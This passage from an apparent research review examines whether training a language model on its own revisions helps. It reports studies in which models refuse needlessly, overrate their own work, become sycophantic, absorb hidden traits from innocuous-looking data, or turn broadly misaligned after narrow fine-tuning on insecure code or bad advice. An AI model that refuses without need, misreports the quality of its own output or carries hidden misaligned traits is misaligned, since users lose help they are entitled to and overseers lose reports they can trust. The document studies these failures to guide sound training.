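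The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and students beat their supervisors in nearly every case. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the task closest to judging revisions.

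Students did better when training encouraged them to trust their own confident predictions over the supervisor's labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between supervisor and student was largest. It helped less when the two models were close in size. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels. It also notes that confidently wrong labels do more damage when the test data differ from the training data.

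Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained without special techniques should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly and so do no better than it. In their experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. The gain here comes from imperfect copying, which appears in Song and colleagues' formula only as a possible loss.

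A student is less likely to copy errors that are hard to predict. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same accuracy. The student became far more accurate than the labels when the errors were random flips, but barely improved on them when the errors came from a simpler model that it could reproduce exactly. In their most extreme test, they put the supervisor's label in each prompt so that the student could copy it directly. The average share of the gap recovered, measured between the supervisor's performance and that of a student trained on correct labels, fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

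### Why a student doesn't learn every mistake

A theory of random noise can't fully explain these results, because a model that always picks its most likely label repeats the same mistake on the same input. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) look instead at inputs similar to each mislabeled one. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a film review but labels most paraphrases of it correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't learn the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong, so it fits more of the labels by getting the original review right.

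For a student that always treats neighbouring inputs alike, and under some further conditions, their bound reduces to

student's error ≤ disagreement with supervisor + α × (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate and c measures how thoroughly mislabelled inputs and correctly labelled ones are mixed together as neighbours. With c = 0, the bound says only that the student's errors can't exceed its disagreements plus the supervisor's errors. If α is 20%, c is 0.9 and the student disagrees with 15% of the labels, its error is at most 8%.

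Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a deliberately crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained model's representation of the text. It cut the error rate from 11% to 4% on negative reviews but did not improve on the rule for positive reviews, where the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The measured c was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, consistent with the theory. The student also did much better than chance on reviews that contained neither word, which the rule could not label.

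Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguish three possible reasons a student can outperform its teacher. The teacher may have fitted the noise in its training data too closely, and the student smooths that out. The student's pretraining may have prepared it better for the task. Or the teacher may supply an easy, task-specific skill, while the student already has a harder, more general one. In their example, a student that can reason learns the vocabulary of a new language from a teacher that cannot reason.

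One analysis of smoothing uses ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to data and penalises large coefficients so that the formula doesn't fit the noise. If the teacher's penalty was too small, a student with a suitable penalty of its own can often do better than the teacher. If the teacher's penalty was at or above its best value, a student of the same kind can never do better.

### What remains when the model teaches itself

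In self-revision, the trained model is usually the reviser itself or a model of the same size and pretraining. The two explanations that rely on a better-prepared student therefore mostly don't apply, and much of the gain that Burns and colleagues measured is probably absent too. Smoothing still applies because it doesn't need a stronger student.

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyzes self-training in linear regression with more parameters than examples. A model learns from noisy data and labels fresh inputs, and a new model of the same kind learns from those labels. If the true pattern is strong and there are twice as many parameters as examples, one such round halves the random error, but the new model also loses a little of the true pattern. If there are at least as many examples as parameters, the new model reproduces the old one exactly. *What Makes a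 Strong Model?* (2026), which also analyzes linear regression, likewise describes training a model on the output of another model of the same kind as pure denoising.

These results are about linear formulas, and language models may behave differently, but they suggest looking for a gain where the revisions contain a lot of random variation for training to remove. Revisions sampled at T = 1, as in *Constitutional AI*, contain plenty, more than if the reviser always wrote its likeliest revision. Long training can also undo the gain. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that, for small image networks with plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training and may get worse if training continues. If the same holds for language models, Bai and colleagues' single pass over their data was sensible.

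Hübotter and colleagues' programming model came to outperform its frozen reviser, which may be an example of such smoothing. But their plain fine-tuning on the reviser's successful answers showed no sign of smoothing.

Another reason to expect less from self-revision than from a strong student is that students copied the mistakes that were easy to imitate, and a reviser's mistakes should be at least as easy for the same model to imitate as for any other. But the trained model has less information than the reviser had, because the training example leaves out the draft and the critique. In Bai and colleagues' grocery-store conversation, a misguided critique led the last revision to drop the warning that theft is illegal. A model can't predict from the question alone when such a critique will turn up. It can learn at most that the warning is sometimes missing, and at a low temperature it will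 usually give the warning. If the reviser makes a mistake regardless of the critique, however, that mistake is predictable from the question, and the trained model will learn it.

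## Random errors and systematic errors in revisions

A model trained on revisions avoids most of the reviser's random errors, which vary from one revision to the next, but learns the systematic errors, which recur.

### The two kinds defined

The difference is easiest to define for answers that are numbers, such as guesses at a film reviewer's score. Let t be the true score, r the score in one revision, and m the average score over many revisions for the same prompt. Then

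average of (r − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (r − m)²

The left side is the average squared error of a single revision. The first term on the right is the systematic error, which is how far the reviser's typical answer is from the true one. The second is the random error, which is how widely the revisions spread around that typical answer.

Suppose the true score is 8 and the revisions average 6.5, with a standard deviation of 2. A single revision then has an expected squared error of 6.25, of which 2.25 is systematic and 4 is random. If a model learns the average of n independent revisions, the random part falls to 4/n, so the total is 2.29 for 100 revisions and 2.2504 for 10,000. The systematic part stays at 2.25 regardless of the number of revisions.

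Burns and colleagues also combined the two kinds of error. They randomly flipped some of the labels from the simpler model, whose labels their student could reproduce exactly. The student's accuracy was close to the simpler model's before the flips, so it had averaged out the random errors and kept the simpler model's systematic errors.

For short answers that aren't numbers, the typical answer is the most common one. Free-text responses have no single most common answer, so a developer has to apply the definition to one feature at a time, such as a response's length or whether it is a refusal.

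### When the wrong answers agree

Suppose 40% of the revisions for some kind of question give the right answer and the other 60% all give the same wrong one. A model that fits these revisions closely is right 40% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature favors the more common answer, which here is wrong, so accuracy falls to 31% at 0.5 and 16% at 0.25. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it is always wrong, and so does worse than its training data.

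More data makes a wrong majority more likely. The wrong answer is in the majority 68% of the time in a sample of five such revisions, and about 98% of the time in a sample of 101.

Revision can raise average accuracy and still introduce a systematic error. Suppose the drafts are right 35% of the time, with the rest split evenly among five wrong answers at 13% each. Revision raises accuracy to 40% but also makes one wrong answer more common than the right one. At the lowest temperature, a model trained on the drafts would always be right, while one trained on the revisions would always be wrong.

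### Sorting the errors in real revisions

| Error in a revision | Usual kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typing slip | Random | Unlucky sampling of one token |
| Stray misreading of the question | Random | Another attempt usually reads it correctly |
| Needless refusal | Systematic | The revision request always pushes towards caution |
| Stock reassurance | Systematic | The same phrase suits many prompts |
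| Added length | Systematic | Revisers add more often than they cut |
| Lost detail | Mixed | Which detail goes may vary, but the loss is always in one direction |
| Confident false belief | Systematic | The model gives the same wrong answer each time |

Several systematic errors come from the revision procedure as much as from the model. The model is asked to remove harmful content but not to restore useful content, so its errors accumulate toward too much caution. Stock phrases can also spread beyond the prompts where they started, as happened when a small model learned to close its answers with endless good wishes.

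A bias toward longer answers is likely wherever a model judges which answer is better. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer more often than people did in each of seven languages, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. A critic with the same bias would presumably ask for additions more often than cuts.

False beliefs are the hardest to deal with because larger models don't seem to have fewer of them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if a model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning as that answer. In nine Qwen and Llama models tested on general-knowledge and science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. A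 larger reviser may therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but a higher proportion of them may be systematic.

Some errors are neither purely random nor purely systematic. A reviser may have the wrong birth year for one author and the wrong birthplace for another. It repeats each mistake when given the same prompt again, but the mistakes have no common direction across prompts. Whether training removes them depends on whether the trained model can predict them. Burns and colleagues' random flips were also fixed for each example, and the student didn't learn them because nothing in the question predicted which labels were flipped. But a model can't infer an author's correct birth year from similar questions, because there are none. And if the trained model is the reviser itself, it can predict the mistake because the wrong year is already in its parameters.

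Errors can also cancel out on average but remain systematic within each category. A reviser that is too cautious on medical questions and too lax on investment questions might have the right average level of caution. The trained model can distinguish the two kinds of question, so it will learn both errors.

### Why a model repeats its own mistakes

If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, it will probably put that date in its draft and miss the error when it critiques the draft. If the draft has the right date by chance, the model may mark it as a mistake. Revision then moves the answers closer to the model's typical answer, whether or not that answer is right.

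Tsui also measured a blind spot for models' own errors. In one set of maths problems, models produced words that signal a correction, such as "Wait", 179.5% more often after errors in the user's message than after the same errors in their own turn.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work. They define self-bias as the model's score for its own answer minus the true score, averaged over many answers. Six models translated sentences from languages such as Yoruba into English, listed the errors in their translations, and revised the translations up to ten times. Each translation's score started at 0 and dropped by 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, with a minimum of −25.

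One of GPT-4's sentences was supposed to describe four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. The first draft instead described four rats developing diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 had replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated", but had not corrected the error about the rats. GPT-4 now gave the sentence a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

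For three of the models, a graduate student rated samples of 50 Yoruba translations before the first revision and after the tenth.

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

None of the three translated measurably better after ten revisions, according to the human ratings, but an automatic measure found their English more fluent and easier to understand. A developer who judged these revisions by how well they read would therefore mistake better English for a more accurate translation.

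Part of the growth in self-bias would occur even if the models' scoring errors were random, because Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. This rule favors revisions that the model happened to overrate. The overrating of first drafts is better evidence of a systematic error than the growth is, because that selection can't have caused it. However, this evidence comes from one rater and from languages that the researchers chose because the models translated them poorly.

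When a separate program with access to a correct translation marked the errors, the models could fix many of them, and all three improved steadily. For these sentences, the failures came more from the critiques than from the rewriting.

Later work suggests that self-bias depends on the model and the task. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models as judges. Eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the harshest on its own work. Such harshness is also a systematic error, and it could lead a reviser to change good drafts needlessly. In the same study, bias was most widespread in open-ended writing. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no self-preference when four models revised answers that a program could check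 for compliance with instructions. Xu and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide to revisions of tone or harmlessness than to revisions with a checkable target.

### Errors that different models share

Using a different model as the reviser or judge helps less with these problems than a developer might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

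Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If k forecasters' errors are equally variable and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging the forecasts leaves this share of the variance:

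ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, averaging removes 53% of the variance. At 0.77 it removes only 15%.

Shared errors also distort judgements of quality. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models are with

similarity = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Two models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions would agree on about 41% by chance. If they actually agree on 65%, their similarity is 0.40.

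Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

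They also repeated the experiment in which a strong student learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The more alike the supervisor and student were, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). When a model trains on its own revisions, supervisor and student are more alike than in any of these pairs, so the student should gain little from differences between the two. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes.

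Tan and colleagues found less overlap between models' mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B made the same mistake just as consistently on only 9.6%. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, which covered only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the much larger Llama model answered correctly, and their models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's fixed mistakes, but when both are wrong they often give the same answer, so their agreement is poor evidence that an answer is right.

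### Traits that no reader can see

Some systematic errors leave nothing in the text for a reader to find. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers, without the instruction about owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the trained copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They also passed on misaligned behaviour this way, after filtering out numbers with negative associations.

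*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which depends on the teacher and student models having the same starting parameters. Under certain conditions, a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any data also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The student's behaviour can then change on subjects that do not appear in the data.

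Gisler and colleagues' own experiment is closer to revision. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase ordinary sentences, such as one about a software update. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases by a model with no such instruction. The preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher and the preference for eagles 11.1 points higher, while the effect for three other animals was small or uncertain. It made little difference if the original sentences insulted the animal, as paraphrases of sentences calling dolphins bullies still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect of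 paraphrases in Llama-3.1-8B with a preference for tigers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, which is not far above the original model's 8.9%.

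In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that subliminal learning is an "artifact". They trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student trained with full fine-tuning named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the one trained with the smallest LoRA add-on. But more distinct examples strengthened the effect, and with far more of them, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same result. The hidden trait therefore behaves like a systematic error, which a model learns better from more data.

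Tang and colleagues found some transfer even between models with different starting parameters and training data, but it was much weaker. Among the students whose preference exceeded that of every control, the median increase was 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data. In the small Pythia models, randomly drawn numbers that matched only the teacher's number frequencies still produced 40% to 92% of the effect. Counting how often each number appears across the whole dataset might therefore reveal part of the signal, even though no single example does.

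Traits transfer most strongly between models that share a base, as the reviser and the trained model usually do in self-revision. If they are the same model under the same instructions, the reviser has no new trait to pass on. The risk comes when the reviser has extra instructions or further training, like the assistant in Constitutional AI. Some of that assistant's habits could have passed to the pretrained model through revisions that looked harmless. None of these experiments tested revisions of a model's own drafts, and most of the traits were preferences for animals, so the size of the risk is unknown. Reading the revisions wouldn't show how large it is. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

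### Telling the two kinds apart

The simplest way to tell random errors from systematic ones is to produce several revisions for each prompt, each from a new draft. Otherwise, a mistake in one draft can carry over into every revision of it and look systematic. Errors that appear in only some of the revisions are random. When all the revisions agree, a developer still needs an answer key or a human check, because they could all be wrong.

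Tan and colleagues measured how misleading agreement between a model's samples can be. They scored error detectors by the chance that the detector rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a detector based on disagreement between samples scored 0.88 on errors that varied from sample to sample and 0.46 on errors that stayed the same.

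A different model can find some of the errors that a model consistently repeats. For Qwen2.5-7B, a detector trained on the model's own internal activations scored 0.83 on these self-consistent errors. Adding the activations of Llama-3.1-70B as it read the same answers raised the score to 0.88, and even a 3-billion-parameter model's activations helped a little.

The second model should fail on different questions, and choosing one from a different company doesn't guarantee that. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a way to choose one without an answer key. They compressed the texts of two models together, which saves more space when the texts share patterns, and corrected for how often each character occurs. Among 38 models, agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 48% lower in the most dissimilar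 pairs than in the most similar. Comparing the meaning of the texts didn't separate the pairs this way. After controlling for meaning and ability, the association between dissimilarity and shared errors was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22), so the method can help draw up a shortlist but can't guarantee that two models will fail on different questions.

Error rates by category can reveal faults that an overall rate hides. Suppose a spot check of 1,000 revisions finds 48 needless refusals, a rate of only 4.8%. If all 48 are among the 80 medical questions, the reviser needlessly refuses 60% of those. A model trained on these revisions may then refuse nearly every medical question if it always gives its most likely answer. The direction of changes can also reveal a consistent tendency, such as adding text if 85 of 100 revisions that change a draft's length make it longer.

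After training, a developer can also test whether the model has learned the reviser's mistakes by comparing their answers on held-out prompts. Suppose the revisions are right on 70% of these prompts and the trained model gives the same answer as the reviser on 80%. Even if the model matches every right revision, it must also match wrong ones on at least 10% of the prompts. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, a sign that their student models had learned some of its mistakes.

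## Whether a few bad revisions can outweigh many good ones

The argument from averages assumes that good revisions can offset bad ones. That may be false if some mistakes do far more harm than an ordinary repair does good, or if a small amount of bad data changes a model's behaviour disproportionately, even on subjects the data don't cover.

### When one mistake costs as much as 200 repairs

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 revisions improve their drafts by one unit of quality each, and 390 make no real difference. The other ten, or 1%, each introduce a serious mistake, such as a dangerous dose of a medicine, that lowers quality by 200 units. The net change is 600 − 2,000 = −1,400 units, or −1.4 per revision, even though improvements outnumber mistakes by 60 to 1. With these counts, the revisions lower quality overall if a mistake does more than 60 times as much harm as an improvement does good.

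The algebra behind the average gain still works here. If the quality score gives serious mistakes their full weight, the average gain is negative and the argument correctly advises against training. Many common measures don't give them that weight, and the same 1,000 revisions can then look like good training data:

| Measure of quality | 600 improvements | 10 mistakes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
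| Which answer is better | 600 wins | 10 losses | Revisions much better |
| Score from 1 to 10, with one point per improvement | +600 | −90 at most | At least +0.51 per revision |
| Harm to users, in units of one improvement | +600 | −2,000 | −1.4 per revision |

A preference model has a similar weakness. An answer that loses 99 comparisons in 100 should score about 4.6 points lower than the other answer, whether it is merely rude or could kill someone. Rising preference scores, like those Bai and colleagues reported for their revisions, therefore can't rule out rare but very harmful mistakes.

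A measure can also miss a large change in common behaviour. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, models trained on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice all scored within one point of the original model on multiple-choice medical tests, but a judge model's ratings of their written advice differed by more than 50 points out of 100.

The trained model will probably avoid the ten mistakes if they are random, but may repeat them if they are systematic. A developer who reads 100 randomly chosen revisions has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the mistakes.

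### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that bad training data on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and training on secure code did not cause it. The faulty code alone does not explain the change, because training on the same insecure code did not cause it, at least on the standard test questions, when the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class.

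The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rate varies with the judge model and the scoring threshold, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways.

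A popular explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already knows how to imitate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this pattern made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Imitating such a character makes every bad answer in the training set more likely, so fine-tuning strengthens the imitation, which then affects answers on other subjects.

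Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They could predict much of the misbehaviour from how close a test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions produced more misbehaviour (the average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73). If the researchers are right, bad revisions should do the most damage on prompts that resemble the ones they were written for.

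The average gain on the training prompts does not reflect this kind of damage under either explanation. A developer could measure that gain perfectly on coding tasks and still not know how the trained model would answer a medical question.

### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of good and bad answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them on standard questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong medical advice to a general instruction-following dataset and measured whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure.

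| Study | Model | Bad data | Measure | Share of bad data with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | Misaligned answers | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 75% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Misaligned answers to code-like prompts | 5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong medical advice | Honesty under pressure | 1% |
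| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong medical advice | Honesty under pressure | 1%, but smaller |

Adding 1% of bad data lowered the honesty score by 25% for Qwen and 8% for Llama, relative to the models before fine-tuning. On a separate deception test, Hu and colleagues put the threshold at 2% bad data for Qwen and about 30% for Llama. The evidence for these thresholds is weak. The reported percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so Qwen's rise from 18.9% to 22.8% amounts to about seven answers. Llama's rate was 30.6% with 30% bad data but 26.7% with 50%, close to the 25.7% it had with none.

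Dubiński and colleagues found an effect that is harder to dismiss. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. With the instruction about Python strings, the rate was 22.3% when 20% of the data was insecure code and 25.0% when 90% was. So 20% insecure code was enough to produce almost the whole effect, which did not show up on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues found that the pattern inside the model linked to dubious characters grew stronger with only 5% bad data, before any misaligned answers appeared.

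The newest series, in *Correct, Don't Delete*, starts with a set that is half bad medical advice and half ordinary conversation. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time after training on it. The experiment then deleted part of the bad advice or had another model rewrite it:

| Share of the bad answers treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after rewriting |
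|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

With rewriting, the misaligned rate fell roughly in line with the amount of bad data. Rewriting half of the bad answers cut their share of the dataset from 50% to 25% and halved the rate. This is consistent with good answers offsetting bad ones, at least in this range. Deleting the same answers instead cut the bad share to about a third, but the rate hardly changed. The share of bad data therefore doesn't predict the rate well on its own, and adding good answers to the same questions matters more than just removing bad ones. With so few training runs, small differences may be noise.

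The number of bad examples matters too. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. A random 5% of that set, about 295 examples, produced a slightly higher rate, while 1% had little effect. But some examples had more influence than others, which a count of bad revisions would miss. Removing a random 20% made almost no difference, while removing the 20% that their calculations ranked as most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

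### Whether errors in revisions are similar

However, the bad answers in these datasets were bad on purpose, and all of them gave the user harmful code or advice. A malicious or reckless author would explain every one. A reviser's mistakes might include a needless refusal, a lost detail and a wrong date, which don't suggest any one kind of author. If emergent misalignment works by strengthening a character, such mixed mistakes should cause less of it.

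Bad revisions may do less harm when their errors are mild and varied, but neither mildness nor variety is a reliable protection. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, reports that training on harmless but odd preferences led to misaligned answers 4.5% to 5.9% of the time, similar to some results from openly malicious data. Low rates of misalignment are therefore hard to interpret, because they may reflect a reaction to any unusual training data.

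Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects and got more broad misalignment than the subjects' separate effects would explain. The experiment used one 14-billion-parameter model, and the data were harmful in all four subjects. It shows that mixing topics doesn't make bad data safe, but it didn't test errors that also differ in direction, as a reviser's errors may.

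Many models resist the effect, which is a better reason for optimism. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Misalignment usually appeared late, and stopping training before then preserved an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task. But smaller models can become misaligned too. Paulo and colleagues found that training on bad advice misaligned every model they tried, including some with only about a billion parameters. A single pass through the data can also be enough to cause misalignment, as it was in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

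### Repair with a little good data

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment rate had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that good data could reverse narrow misalignment without matching the original bad data. If this holds for revisions, good revisions in a training set might undo much of the harm from bad ones.

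Later results are less encouraging. Good data can still repair a model, but how well it does so depends on the kind of data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first saw a model recover after only 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they matched the lengths. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, a short round of further training on corrected medical answers lowered the misaligned rate by 12.5 points more than the same amount of training on ordinary conversation.

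Some misbehaviour can also survive training without showing up in standard tests. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but still gave them 0.41% of the time to code-like prompts. The training had therefore removed most of the problem. However, in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which mixing clean data with harmful data made the harmful effect stronger.

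### Tests on a model's own answers

Most of this evidence comes from data that another model wrote. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the closest test on self-revisions. Africa and Mani first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in a particular way. In one of their methods, each model then wrote a draft, reviewed it and wrote an improved version, and they fine-tuned the model on these revisions.

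Training on revisions lowered the misaligned rate of models with emergent misalignment in about three quarters of the runs, by 5.3 points on average. But in sycophantic models, it raised the rate of confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem by an average of 7.8 points.

Africa and Mani also trained models on their unrevised drafts, a control that Bai and colleagues lacked. This lowered emergent misalignment by 0.8 points and sycophancy by 0.7. Revising therefore seems to have helped reduce emergent misalignment but caused the increase in sycophancy, although the control covered fewer models. Africa and Mani suggest that training on a model's own output weakens behaviour that varies a lot and strengthens behaviour that is consistent. The sycophantic answers were a systematic error because they followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise. Across all their methods, the increase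 in sycophancy came mostly from base models without instruction training.

The answer again depends on the measure. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, scores rose after training in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. The runs used several methods of training on a model's own output, so revision was not the only cause.

Experiments on other self-generated data also give mixed results. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, with an instruction that asked for them. When the test included the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own wrong answers and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. A model's own mistakes may change it less because they are closer to what it would have written. However, Qwen3-32B did not show the same advantage from training on its own answers.

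Harm can also appear without any bad answers at the start. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained models on their own answers to harmful requests while adding a harmless cue such as "Excellent". The answers were safe at first, but one model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%. These answers were not revisions, but the result means that checking the first set for visible faults is not enough.

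Self-revised data thus provides some support for the reply that good data can repair a model, since Africa and Mani's misaligned models usually improved after training on their own revisions. The reply that revision errors are too mild and mixed to spread has no such support, because Africa and Mani started with models that were already misaligned. Testing that reply would require an ordinary reviser and training sets with different known shares of the answers it spoiled.

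## Learning from data that is no better than the model

Two lines of research report models improving after training on data no better than what they already write, even though fine-tuning on revisions would seem to make sense only if the revisions were better. In one, a model learns from the difference between two answers, neither of which needs to be as good as its own. In the other, a model trains on its own unchecked answers, and the gain seems to come from how the researchers sampled them.

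### Preference pairs and DPO

Fine-tuning pulls a model towards every example, good or bad. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs to push it towards the better answer (the chosen one) and away from the worse (the rejected one). For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). At the start both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if the probabilities of both answers fall.

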